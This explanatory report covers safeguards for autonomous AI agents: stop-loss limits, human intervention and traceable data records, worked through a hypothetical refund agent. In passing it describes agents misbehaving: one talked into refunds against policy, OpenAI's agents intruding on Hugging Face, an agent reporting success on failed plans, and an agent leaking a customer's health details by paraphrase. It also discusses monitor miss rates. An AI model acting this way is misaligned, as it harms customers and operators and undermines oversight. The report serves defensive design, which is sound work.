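# Stop-loss limits, human intervention and traceable data flows as safeguards for autonomous AI systems

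## What the three safeguards are and why they depend on each other

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, place trades and move money. Because nobody checks each step, an agent can repeat an error many times before anyone notices. Three kinds of safeguard address this problem while the agent is running: automatic limits that halt it at a preset loss or count, means for people to interrupt or redirect it, and records of what it does with data. Governments, AI companies and coalitions work on rules for such systems. One coalition, the Partnership on AI, describes itself in *Response to the National Institutes of Standards and Technology Request for Information* as bringing together academics, civil society groups and companies that build or use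 AI.

### How an agent works

In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can issue a refund that a chatbot could only describe. Each request an agent makes to outside software, whether to send an email, run code or move money, is a tool call.

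The model only produces text. It proposes an action as a tool call, ordinary software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in its documentation for programmers, in which a coding agent has to repair a fault in a program's login code. In the first turn, the model produces a tool call to run the program's tests. The surrounding software runs them, and three fail. In the second turn, the model produces calls to read two files and receives their contents. In the third, it edits one of the files and has the tests run again, and all three pass. The fourth turn contains a short report and no tool call, which ends the cycle.

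Programmers who use this software can cap the number of turns or the dollars spent on a run. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have ended the login repair before the edit, and that without a cap the cycle continues until the model finishes on its own. These caps help when an agent repeats itself without making progress. However, they limit only the agent's own turns and spending, and an agent can delete a customer database in a single inexpensive turn.

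An agent usually involves two organisations, the developer that trained the model and the operator that runs the agent. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues call the operator the "system deployer" and note that one company can fill both roles, or several can share one. The distinction matters for safeguards because the operator typically connects the agent to its tools and knows the business, while the developer determines what the model can do and how it tends to behave.

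### A refund agent that goes wrong

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle refunds. The agent normally issues 6 refunds a minute, averaging $50 each, or $300 a minute. After a fault, it issues 60 a minute at the same average, all of them wrong. The shop now loses $3,000 a minute, or $50 a second. If nobody intervenes for an hour, it loses $180,000.

The figures are invented, but people in the trade often worry about this situation. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy after a customer had persuaded it to grant one and then left a glowing review. Nobody had hacked the agent. This is weak evidence, since it is an anecdote from a company that sells advice on such systems. Somewhat broader evidence suggests that operators often have to withdraw agents of this kind. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t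 cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications company Sinch, in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. A rollback can have many causes, most of them presumably less serious than a runaway loss.

The shop could put three safeguards in place. The first is a stop-loss function, a rule that automatically halts an agent when a measured quantity, such as money spent or records changed, reaches a preset limit. For example, the shop might halt the agent once it has paid out $1,000 within any 60-second period. Normal business stays far below that limit, and the faulty agent reaches it in under 20 seconds.

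An intervention mechanism is anything that lets a person approve, block, correct, slow, take over or stop an agent's work. It might be an approval step for large refunds, or a switch that a supervisor can use.

Data-flow transparency means being able to trace what data an agent read, where the data came from, and where the agent sent it. For each refund, the shop could find the order, the customer's message and the version of the refund policy the agent read, as well as the account that received the money.

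### Where the term "stop-loss" comes from

Traders use a stop-loss order to close a position at a preset loss. Someone who owns a $20 share can tell the broker to sell if the price falls to $18. The SEC's *Stop, Stop-Limit, and Trailing Stop Orders*, an investor bulletin from the US securities regulator's staff, warns that the stop price is only a trigger. Once the market reaches it, the broker sells at whatever price is available, which may be much worse. A brief dip can also trigger the sale shortly before the price recovers. Some brokers use the last completed sale to decide when the stop price has been reached, while others use quoted prices.

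All three warnings also apply to agents. The shop's rule triggers at $1,000, but the shop loses another $50 for every second the halt takes to work, so the final loss will exceed the limit. A rush of genuine returns after a holiday could trigger the rule when nothing is wrong (a false positive). The shop also has to decide whether to count the refunds the agent has requested or only those the bank has paid.

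A stop-loss limit on an AI agent does less than the trading order it is named after. The trading order sells the shares, which ends the trader's exposure. Halting an agent only prevents further actions, and the refunds it has already paid stay paid until someone recovers them. Shavit and colleagues compare automatic shutdowns to the stock market's circuit breakers, which are a closer match because they suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount.

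For AI trading agents, "stop-loss" keeps its original meaning. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) compared the loss on each losing trade with the stop the agent declared when it opened the position. It found that 97.5% of the total gross loss stayed within the declared limits, and 1.5% of losing trades overshot their limit by more than half. The agents were also limited to five open positions at a time. They kept to this limit in 23 of 24 runs. In the remaining run, one agent breached it for a sustained period, which an average across all runs would have hidden.

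"Stop-loss" is a trading term with no standard definition in AI. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for a small model that reads a coding agent's recent steps, estimates whether the run will fail its final tests, and ends the run early to save computing costs. The paper contrasts this with caps on steps or spending, which can cut off a run that would have succeeded, but prediction can do that too. On one set of software-repair tasks, the system preserved 99% of the runs that would have succeeded but caught only 5% of those that would have failed. On a costlier set, with the same coding model, it lowered the cost per solved task by 24% but stopped more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. That trade-off may be acceptable for reducing wasted computing time, but a shop that wants to limit its losses needs a rule that triggers at a known amount, whatever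 a model predicts.

Terms are no more settled in the trade press. Stephen Bigelow, writing for TechTarget, calls automatic spending and rate limits "circuit breakers" and "governors", treats both as parts of an AI "kill switch", and notes that there is no overarching design standard for kill switches. Anyone comparing products therefore has to check what each one measures, what value triggers it and what it then halts.

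### How the safeguards differ from sandboxing and training

Operators also protect themselves by sandboxing, which means restricting in advance what an agent can reach. A sandboxed refund agent could read orders and issue refunds but could not open the payroll system. Developers train models to behave well, for example to ask when an instruction is unclear, or to assume that users would rather not have their money spent.

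Training and sandboxing are both worth having, but neither would have saved the shop. The refund tool is the one tool the agent must have, and a sandbox that lets it issue correct refunds also lets it issue wrong ones. Training makes faults less likely but does not rule them out. Shavit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers could not guarantee a model's behaviour to the businesses that build on it, and they doubted that existing sandboxes would contain highly capable agents. Stop-loss functions, intervention mechanisms and records are for cases where an agent does harm despite its training and within its permitted access, or escapes its sandbox.

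The line between a sandbox and a stop-loss function is not always clear. Payment software that refuses any single refund above $200 restricts the agent in advance, while software that adds up refunds and halts the agent when the total reaches $1,000 within a minute is a stop-loss function. The shop's faulty refunds average $50, so the $200 limit would let most or all of them through.

### Why each safeguard needs the others

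A limit can act only on a quantity that somebody measures. The $1,000 rule requires a running total of refunds that is accurate to within a few seconds. The shop also based the $1,000 figure on its normal business of $300 a minute, which it knows only from its past records. If the agent had instead kept to 6 refunds a minute but got every one wrong, the count and the total would have stayed normal. The rule would never have triggered, and the shop would have lost $5 a second until someone compared the refunds with the orders. Similarly, Bigelow says that a switch meant to stop an agent from sending out sensitive data needs a tool that checks the agent's output for such data.

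People, in turn, can intervene only in what they can see, and only if they see it soon enough. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* lists the obstacles: systems that act too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to challenge them, network delays, and supervisors who lack the information they need. In the shop, if a supervisor takes two minutes to work out whether the refunds are genuine, another $6,000 goes out. An automatic limit is valuable partly because it halts the agent, which gives the supervisor time to investigate and decide whether to start it again.

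Requiring human approval before every action does not remove the need for a limit. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 AI systems that trade options, a market where potential losses on some positions are unlimited. Two broker products in the sample required the customer to approve every order, but both still allowed such positions. The value of an approval depends on how well the approver understands what is on the screen, and Shavit and colleagues add that people who must approve many actions have little time to consider each. Many of the systems had neither safeguard in full. In 17 of the 26, an order could go through without a mandatory human step, and only 10 of the 22 that could place orders had a complete limit that applied before the trade.

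People may fail to stop a system even when they can see the problem and have a working switch. Perez argues that stopping a system depends on a technical means of interruption, someone with the authority to use it, evidence that justifies its use, and agreement about whose knowledge counts. In his plainest example, which does not involve AI, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee halted the escalator. He died ten days later. The hazard was visible, and anyone present was allowed to press the button. A night-shift worker at the shop who sees the refunds going out is in a harder position, because that worker may not know whether the refunds are wrong or whether junior staff are allowed to switch off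 the agent.

A record does not stop errors. If the shop logs everything perfectly during the hour of the fault, it will have an exact list of 3,600 wrong refunds, which is valuable for getting the money back and finding the cause. Shavit and colleagues recommend such a record because, unlike approvals, it hardly slows the agent down, but they add that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first.

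The safeguards depend on each other only partly. A defender can sometimes stop an agent while knowing very little about it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, halted an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, although it did have to notice the activity on its own systems. The connections between the safeguards also create a weakness. If the shop's automatic limit and its supervisor's screen both take their figures from the same refund counter, and that counter freezes at the last normal value, the limit does not trigger and the supervisor sees nothing unusual. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. A second figure from an independent source, such as the bank's record of payments, guards against it.

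These connections determine the order of the work. An operator first chooses which of its agents need a stop control, since a control costs money and an agent that only drafts text may not justify much spending. Recording comes next, because limits and alerts both depend on the records. Once the operator knows from the records what normal activity looks like, it can set the limits, then assign people to answer the alerts and give them the authority to act. Those people need a working stop, so the operator builds one and tests it before there is any trouble. Finally, the operator proves to an outsider, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator, that the safeguards work as it claims.

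## Deciding which agents need a stop control, and how strong

The shop in the refund example probably runs other agents too, such as one that summarises staff meetings and one that looks after the servers behind its website. The summariser is unlikely to lose $180,000 in an hour, so the shop needs a way to decide where a stop control is worth adding.

### The Partnership on AI's framework

The Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, offers one. Its 13 authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub as well as academics and policy researchers. In the report, real-time failure detection means automated monitoring that follows an agent as it acts, flags anything unusual, and either halts the agent or calls in a person.

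The report grades agents by how much they can influence their digital environment and focuses on Levels 3 to 5, where agents act on their own over several steps. These agents inherit the underlying model's errors and add new ones, because a mistake in one step can carry into the next. This numbering is not standard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also has five levels, but bases them on the user's role, from operator to observer.

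Three factors then determine how robust the detection should be. The Partnership gives examples for both ends of each.

| Factor | Greater need for controls | Less need |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; work in a regulated high-risk field; changes to critical code or systems | Scheduling; summarising; writing CVs or web pages |
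| Reversibility: how easily someone can correct or undo a failure | Financial transactions; deleting or overwriting data; sending messages | Work in a test environment; actions through outside services that can sometimes undo them |
| Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do | Free choice and combination of tools; memory that lasts between sessions; extended planning | Predefined tools and workflows; short-lived memory |

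Higher stakes justify spending more on controls. If an action is hard to reverse, the check has to come before it, since a later check can only record the damage. If an agent can combine tools freely, someone has to watch more of its behaviour, because it can go wrong in more ways than an agent that follows a fixed workflow.

Because no single control catches every failure, the Partnership on AI recommends layers of checks before actions, during them and across several steps. For the refund agent, software could compare each refund with the order before paying, stop a batch of payments if the bank starts returning errors, and total the refunds made each minute. Checks across steps depend on good records, which agent software does not consistently produce, according to another Partnership report.

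There is some evidence that late checks are not enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 cases of agent failure. In 152 of them, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people. In 60, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect, so only an earlier check could have helped.

### How many agents can change anything

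Most agents run inside companies, so nobody can directly count how many take consequential actions. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) counted their tools instead. Many developers offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. They publish small programs called MCP servers, each containing one or more tools.

Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Removing duplicates, entries that no user had starred, and entries that an AI model classified as invalid left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The same model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the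 model's classification 81% of the time.

Action tools made up 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser, drove most of the rise. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as systems administration. Finance was an exception. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

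These figures show what developers install, which is only a rough guide to what agents do. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. A download records an installation, so it counts the same whether the server is never used or an agent sends thousands of emails through it. Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, even if the agent used only the reading tools. The data leave out private tools and most of the ready-made connections in chatbots, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites the same rise as a change in the tools "agents use", which is more than download data can show.

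A tool's class also doesn't indicate how its use is supervised. The same payment tool may run unattended in one business and need a manager's approval in another, so operators have to rate each agent as they have set it up.

### Rating three agents

The operator lists every tool call the agent can make and rates the agent by the worst one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from the company Two Much Labs, applies this rule to reversibility. It sorts tool calls into five classes, from calls that only read data to calls whose effects no backup can undo, such as sending content to outsiders. Any call its software does not recognise goes into the most severe class. MCP lets publishers label their own tools as read-only or destructive, which saves work, but an operator should not depend on these labels. They did not match the class Waghmare and Sufi had assigned for 118 of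 481 tools, although the assigned classes are drafts and may also be wrong.

The meeting summariser reads a transcript and saves a summary in a shared folder. The stakes are low, anyone can correct or delete the file, and the agent follows the same steps each time. It needs only a cap on turns and spending, and a person who reads a few of the summaries. But small changes would alter the rating. If the meetings cover salaries or illness, the agent has access to sensitive personal data, so the shop should restrict which transcripts the agent can open. If the agent emails the summary to everyone on the invitation, nobody can take the message back, so a person should check the recipients first.

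The refund agent handles customers' financial data and can lose $3,000 a minute. These high stakes call for an automatic limit and a supervisor who can respond whenever the agent is running. The Partnership classes financial transactions, which include refunds, as irreversible, so each refund needs a check before payment. Software confirms that the order exists and has not already been refunded, and a supervisor approves unusually large amounts. The agent's affordances are narrow, since it only looks up orders, reads the refund policy and pays. Counts and fixed comparisons can therefore cover most of what might go wrong, and the shop has little need for a second AI model to read the agent's reasoning.

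The server agent can run any command on the live servers, and one bad command could take the whole website down. With stakes this high, the shop needs an engineer on call, with a stop that works even if the agent has damaged the shop's other systems. Reversibility varies by command. Restarting a program usually does no lasting harm, while deleting the order database may be permanent. The agent does both through the same tool, so the shop has to check the content of each call, which can be difficult. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database command that starts with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may still change something. Deletions and changes to access rights should require approval, and the shop should save a copy of the data before any deletion. Because the agent's affordances are wide, the shop also needs checks across steps, such as an alert when the agent reaches a system that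 its task does not involve.

An operator cannot always apply the control that a rating requires. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings where one organisation governs all the agents, settings where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. The shop governs all three of its agents, but if customers start sending their own agents to ask for refunds, the shop can halt its refund agent but not theirs.

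### Where the ratings mislead

A single $50 refund is trivial, so a shop that rated the agent on one refund would give it weak controls. None of the three factors measures how often an agent acts. Carmakers rate hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, a method the Partnership's report cites as a model, according to the newsletter RWATimes (2026). An operator could add exposure by rating the worst hour of an agent's work as well as its worst single action.

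Different steps can also combine to cause a harm that none of them would cause alone. Reading a customer file and later sending a message are both ordinary steps for an agent, but together they may leak data. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* traces such failures to permissions that apply to individual operations, while the consequences build up across them.

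Waghmare and Sufi tested a partial remedy, a rule that treats sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have required approval for that action in 18 of those runs, and the new rule in all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the new rule would have added only nine approval requests to the simple rule's 1,895. All 11 additional catches depended on treating web visits as a way for data to leak, and a replay cannot show whether a person would have refused the request.

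An agent's permissions can grow in small steps too. In The Indian Express article *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, said that agents gain access to more tools and systems without anyone reassessing whether they still need them. "Nothing dramatic happens in any single moment," he said. An operator can guard against this by repeating the rating whenever an agent gets a new tool.

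Actions can often be reversed only for a limited time. The Partnership's examples of reversible work include actions through outside services with "conditional reversibility", and the condition may be a deadline. Suppose the shop's payment company lets it cancel a refund within four hours. The agent develops the slow fault from the earlier example and pays out $300 a minute in wrong refunds without triggering a limit. If the fault begins at 10 p.m. and staff find it at 8 a.m., they can cancel the refunds made since 4 a.m. but not the $108,000 paid out before then. The shop can treat refunds as reversible only if someone reliably finds errors within four hours.

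According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration also requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has already seen, received or acted on the change. When they restored text files from saved copies, the original contents came back, but any later work disappeared. Even specialists find these judgements difficult. Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and put 67 of the tools in a more severe class. Some of the differences concerned who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change.

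Operators may also never apply the ratings. Srikumar and Nguyen say that companies currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They offer no survey to support the claim, but it is plausible. The summariser's logs are short and cheap to keep, while the server agent's are enormous, so an operator with a fixed budget could end up with complete records only for the summariser, the agent that matters least.

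Srikumar and Nguyen recommend tiered monitoring instead, heavy for high-stakes agents and lighter for the rest. They point to network security, where engineers cut costs by recording perhaps one data packet in a thousand. Sampling would suit the summariser, but on the server agent it would almost certainly miss the one command that deletes a database. Another of their examples fits the server agent better. Anthropic runs a light check on all the traffic to its models and reserves heavier analysis for the small share that the check flags, which cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%. The shop could likewise check every server command against fixed rules and have an AI model examine only the suspicious ones.

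### Constraint or monitoring

Some people think monitoring is the wrong approach and that operators should instead constrain agents by design, through sandboxing and limits on their capabilities. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes building fully autonomous agents at all, citing safety risks that include loss of life. Constraint has a clear advantage where it is possible, because an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, however fast it acts and whether or not anyone is available to intervene. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that describing the agents that broke into Hugging Face as "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

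Srikumar and Nguyen agree that constraints matter, but reply that constraints alone "assume you can predict failures" and that monitoring is for those nobody can predict. Srikumar leads the Partnership's AI safety programme and helped write its report, so she has a stake in the answer. Still, *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives a technical reason to take their reply seriously. Engineers could list the possible failures of some older systems in advance and design a recovery for each, but the failures of agents are open-ended and include plans that fail while the software reports success.

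The reply is too sweeping. To constrain an agent, an operator has to foresee the harm, which is easier than foreseeing the failure that leads to it. If the server agent has no permission to delete, no bug, hacker or misunderstood instruction can make it wipe the database, and the shop need not have thought of any of them. Unpredictability matters for the permissions an agent needs, such as the refund agent's permission to pay.

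Monitoring can catch failures that nobody listed beforehand, but it misses many. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors trained only on healthy runs. In tests on 2,823 runs, they detected 71% of failures at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The paper also reports that fixed checks, such as recalculating a total from the figures the agent had received, did about as well at finding failures on the same runs, and that their alerts were more often correct. Such checks work only where someone knows what a correct result looks like.

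Because nearly three in ten failures go undetected, having a monitor does not justify leaving an agent with permissions it does not need. It makes sense to remove those permissions first and then rate the rest. The shop could let the server agent read a copy of the order database and leave deletions to its engineers, which would probably cost less than monitoring every command. It can remove fewer permissions from the refund agent, so protection there has to come mainly from limits and checks on the payments.

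## Recording what an agent does with data

The shop can check the refund agent's payments only if its software records each one. Ordinary business software already keeps logs, but they mostly show whether the software is running properly. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *agent observability what to track first* points out that an agent can finish a run without an error message and still have called the wrong tool or worked from out-of-date data. All 3,600 wrong refunds in the earlier example would appear in an ordinary log as successful payments. To discover that they were wrong, someone has to know what the agent read and what it was trying to do.

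### What one entry contains

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend a record that connects each action to the original request, the permission and policy behind it, the tool call, the data involved, the time, and any check or handover to a person. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) adds an entry at the start of each task for the agent's objectives, limits and settings, and further entries whenever a person approves, overrides or corrects something. For a single $50 refund, the shop's entry might look like this:

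| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Task and step | Task 7f3a, step 4, started by step 3 |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:02:31 UTC |
| Agent and model | Refund agent 2.3, running on the model's August 2026 release |
| Instruction | Customer message 91177, asking for a refund on a broken kettle |
| Policy in force | Refund policy, version 12 |
| Tool called | Issue refund |
| Data read | Order 48213; customer record 5520 |
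| Data sent | $50.00 and the order's payment reference, to the payment company |
| Permission used | Refunds up to $200 without approval, granted by the head of customer service |
| Check before payment | Order exists, no earlier refund: passed |
| Result | Payment company accepted the request, reference R-88210; bank has not yet confirmed |

The version numbers help the shop trace how far a fault has spread. If the errors began with version 12 of the refund policy, staff can list every refund the agent made under that version. The permission field shows who authorised the agent to pay. A password or access key cannot show this, because it determines what the agent is able to do, which may be much more than anyone intended. The result field distinguishes requested payments from completed ones, so the shop can set a limit on either.

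The software around the model should write the entry, since the model's own account of its work may be wrong or incomplete. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary can hide the step where the decisive action took place. Writing the entry in two parts, one before the tool call and one after, is also safer. If the system crashes in between, the shop has a request with no result, so staff know to ask the payment company what happened.

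The record should also include how much data the agent processes. AAIF describes a sales agent at Port of Context that kept failing partway through its runs. Staff found the cause only when someone counted the tokens, the small units of text a model processes. The agent was reading so much raw text that it hit a usage limit.

According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), an organisation's combined entries also form an inventory of its AI systems that is more complete and current than a register kept by hand. Many operators seem to need such an inventory. The monitoring company Monte Carlo reports in *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) that 63% of the engineers and developers it surveyed who had deployed agents quickly had already found an agent using data or systems they did not know about.

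### Joining entries into a trace

A refund issued by an agent leaves entries in several places, such as the agent's software, the order database, the payment company and the email service. A trace links these entries into a single record of the task. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a platform for governing AI systems, calls traces the connectors that turn separate logs and measurements into a chronological account.

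When a task begins, the software generates a random number for it and sends this number along with every request. It also gives each step its own number and records the number of the step that caused it. To reconstruct the refund, an engineer searches every log for task 7f3a and arranges the results by which step started which. Sorting by time alone is less reliable, because the clocks on two computers may disagree by more than the time between two steps. If the refund agent passes part of its work to a second agent, that agent's steps carry the same task number, so the engineer can see who started them.

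This works only if each system passes the number on. If the agent uses tools through MCP, the agent's software has to include the number in the request, and the MCP server has to forward it to the database or payment system behind it. If the server drops the number, the trace ends there. The payment company is unlikely to open its logs to the shop, so the sample entry includes the company's reference for the payment.

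Systems also need to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring data, argues in its *AI Agent Observability* that a common format keeps operators from being tied to one supplier's products. Names still differ in practice. *Traccia* gives example standard field names beginning with "llm", whereas Mochi Second Brain's *AI Agent Observability*, an unsigned personal wiki, lists OpenTelemetry names beginning with "gen_ai". Someone who searches for one set will miss entries that use the other. The wiki also lists message text as an optional field. Leaving it out protects privacy, but a shop that never turned the option on might know that the agent had read a customer's message but not what it said.

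### What agent software records today

Researchers proposed ways to track AI agents across company boundaries before businesses widely used agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined three such measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier is a marker on an agent's requests that lets a bank or website recognize that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. An attached "agent card" could list the underlying model's test results and past incidents, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If a regulator received complaints about a financial scam, it could use the identifier on the payments to find the agent card, then ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

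Chan and colleagues wanted both operators and tool providers to keep logs, because only the operator sees how a tool affects the agent's behaviour and only the provider sees what the agent does to the tool. Banks and other providers could enforce the scheme by refusing requests from agents without an identifier. However, they did not call for immediate adoption, and they asked for more research on how such measures might harm privacy.

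Logging has since become common within companies. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 professionals for its *State of Agent Engineering* (2026). Nearly 89% had some form of observability, meaning they could tell from a system's records what it was doing. Tracking agents across companies has progressed less. Hugging Face's defenders could not tell whose agents had broken in, although an intruder's agents might not have carried an identifier anyway. In July 2026 Srikumar and Nguyen were still calling for a shared trace format that would cover which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They noted that a bank's agent data is spread among several organisations that do not share it.

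Even within one company, an agent's logs may be inadequate. The Partnership on AI's 2026 report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* found that today's agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, do not consistently generate the records businesses need for monitoring. An operator can't easily fix this by buying a better dashboard, because a dashboard can display only what the framework records.

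*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists eight functions missing from Agentverse, a service that hosts agents for developers, including traces across systems, a record of what each agent cost to run, a searchable history and alerts for unusual behaviour. Developers had to keep fetching the latest part of a log that discarded its older entries. A shop that relied on such a log might find in the morning that the record of the night's first wrong refunds was already gone.

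Few monitoring products and agent frameworks can monitor how agents affect each other, for example when one agent's error spreads to the next. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviewed such tools against four kinds of control, and only 14% had even a partial ability to do this. For each of the other three kinds, the share was at least 82%.

In Monte Carlo's survey of 165 engineers, developers and technical leads, only 47% said they could easily trace a failure from end to end, and 62% named agent behaviour as a blind spot. The 47% figure is compatible with LangChain's 89%, since a company can record a lot of data without being able to connect it. Monte Carlo profits if companies worry about this problem, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the general pattern.

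### Following data with labels

A trace can show that the agent read customer record 5520 and sent an email two steps later, but not whether the email contained anything from the record. *AI Agent Observability Explained*, a blog post by the data-security vendor Cyera, claims that no mainstream tool can properly show which agents have handled a given sensitive record, or how far it travelled through tools, other agents and stored memory.

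One way to trace data is to label it. When data leaves the customer database, software labels it "customer record". Anything that software makes from the data gets the same label, and a file made from two sources gets the labels of both. Before the agent sends something out, the software checks its labels against a list of what each recipient is allowed to receive. For example, the payment company may be allowed to receive payment details, while a kettle manufacturer may not be allowed to receive anything labelled "customer record".

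In the case of the broken kettle, the customer's record contains her name, her address and a note that she returned the kettle late because she was in hospital. A member of staff asks the agent to report the defect to the manufacturer. If the agent attaches the record to its email, the software blocks the email because the attachment still has its label. The software also blocks the email if the agent copies part of the record into a spreadsheet and attaches that instead, because the spreadsheet inherits the label.

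The agent might instead write, "The buyer was receiving medical treatment and could not return the kettle sooner." This sentence shares no phrase with the note, so software that labels only files and copied text would leave it unlabelled, and the manufacturer would learn something about the customer's health. This can happen during routine work, without anyone attacking the system. The label is lost because the model mixes everything it has read, and ordinary software cannot tell which source a sentence came from.

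The shop could label everything the model writes after it reads a customer record. That would stop the sentence about medical treatment, but also "The lid broke on first use", which the manufacturer needs to know. If the agent has a lasting memory, nearly everything it writes will eventually carry the label. The rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested against data leaks is a coarse version of the same idea, and its list of approved destinations keeps it from interrupting too much normal work.

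It is better to keep some data away from the model. The model can work with a placeholder such as "customer's address", and ordinary software fills in the real address after checking where the message is going. This works for addresses and account numbers, which the agent has to pass on but not understand. The agent must read the customer's complaint, however, so the shop could split that job into two runs. The first run reads the complaint and fills in a form that offers only fixed choices, such as the product and the broken part. The second run sees only the form and writes to the manufacturer. If the customer mentioned a hospital stay, the form has no option for passing that on. The manufacturer also loses any useful detail that the form doesn't cover.

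### Making changes to the log visible

Someone at the shop may be tempted to edit the log after an expensive mistake. Shi and DiFranzo ask for records that are tamper-evident enough for an audit, so that any later change leaves a visible sign. A common method uses a hash, a short code that a mathematical function calculates from text. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same code.

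In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the code for entry *n* is

hash(*n*) = H(contents of entry *n*, hash(*n* − 1))

If entry 4 records a refund of $500 and an employee changes it to $50, the hash of entry 4 changes too. Entry 5 still contains the old hash, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. To hide the change, the employee would have to recalculate entry 5 and every entry after it.

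Someone who controls the whole log can do this very quickly. The method therefore protects the shop's records from the shop itself only if the shop regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. If the auditor receives a hash every hour, the auditor can prove any change to entries more than an hour old. The shop could still alter or delete the most recent entries undetected.

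A chain of hashes also cannot show events that never entered the log. If the agent makes a payment through a connection that the logging software does not cover, the payment will be missing from the log but the chain will still be intact. An entry that was false when the software wrote it will also have a valid hash. The shop needs a second source to find gaps. If the bank lists 3,600 refunds for the hour and the log contains 3,540, 60 refunds went unrecorded. The shop can reduce the risk of gaps by sending every tool call through one program that writes the entry first and refuses the call if it cannot write, but refunds then stop whenever the log is not working.

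### What to keep, and at what cost

Complete records can be expensive. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. In 57% of their organisations, observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored, and half had received an unexpected bill for monitoring data that year. These figures cover all of a company's monitoring, not just its monitoring of agents.

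The refund agent would add little to such a bill. At 6 refunds a minute, it handles 8,640 a day. If each refund takes five steps, and each step adds a 20-kilobyte log entry containing the full message text, the log grows by 864 megabytes a day, or about 315 gigabytes a year. With short entries of 1 kilobyte, it grows by about 16 gigabytes a year. A year's log of either size would fit on an ordinary laptop, although a monitoring service may charge much more to process and index the data than a disk costs. Srikumar and Nguyen call complete logging impractical, but they have larger systems in mind, such as a bank that records every reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents as it takes on new clients. They advise businesses to choose a useful level of detail instead.

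Sampling saves money, but its value depends on what the records are for. If the shop kept one refund trace in a hundred, the hour of 3,600 wrong refunds would leave about 36 traces. These would probably be enough to find the cause, but not to get the money back, because the shop would have no trace of the other 3,564 refunds. If the agent leaked a single customer's record, the sample would have a 99% chance of missing it. A sensible compromise is to keep a short entry for every tool call that changes something or sends data out, and the full text for only a sample of tasks. The software can also wait until each task ends and keep the full text if the task produced an error or a complaint.

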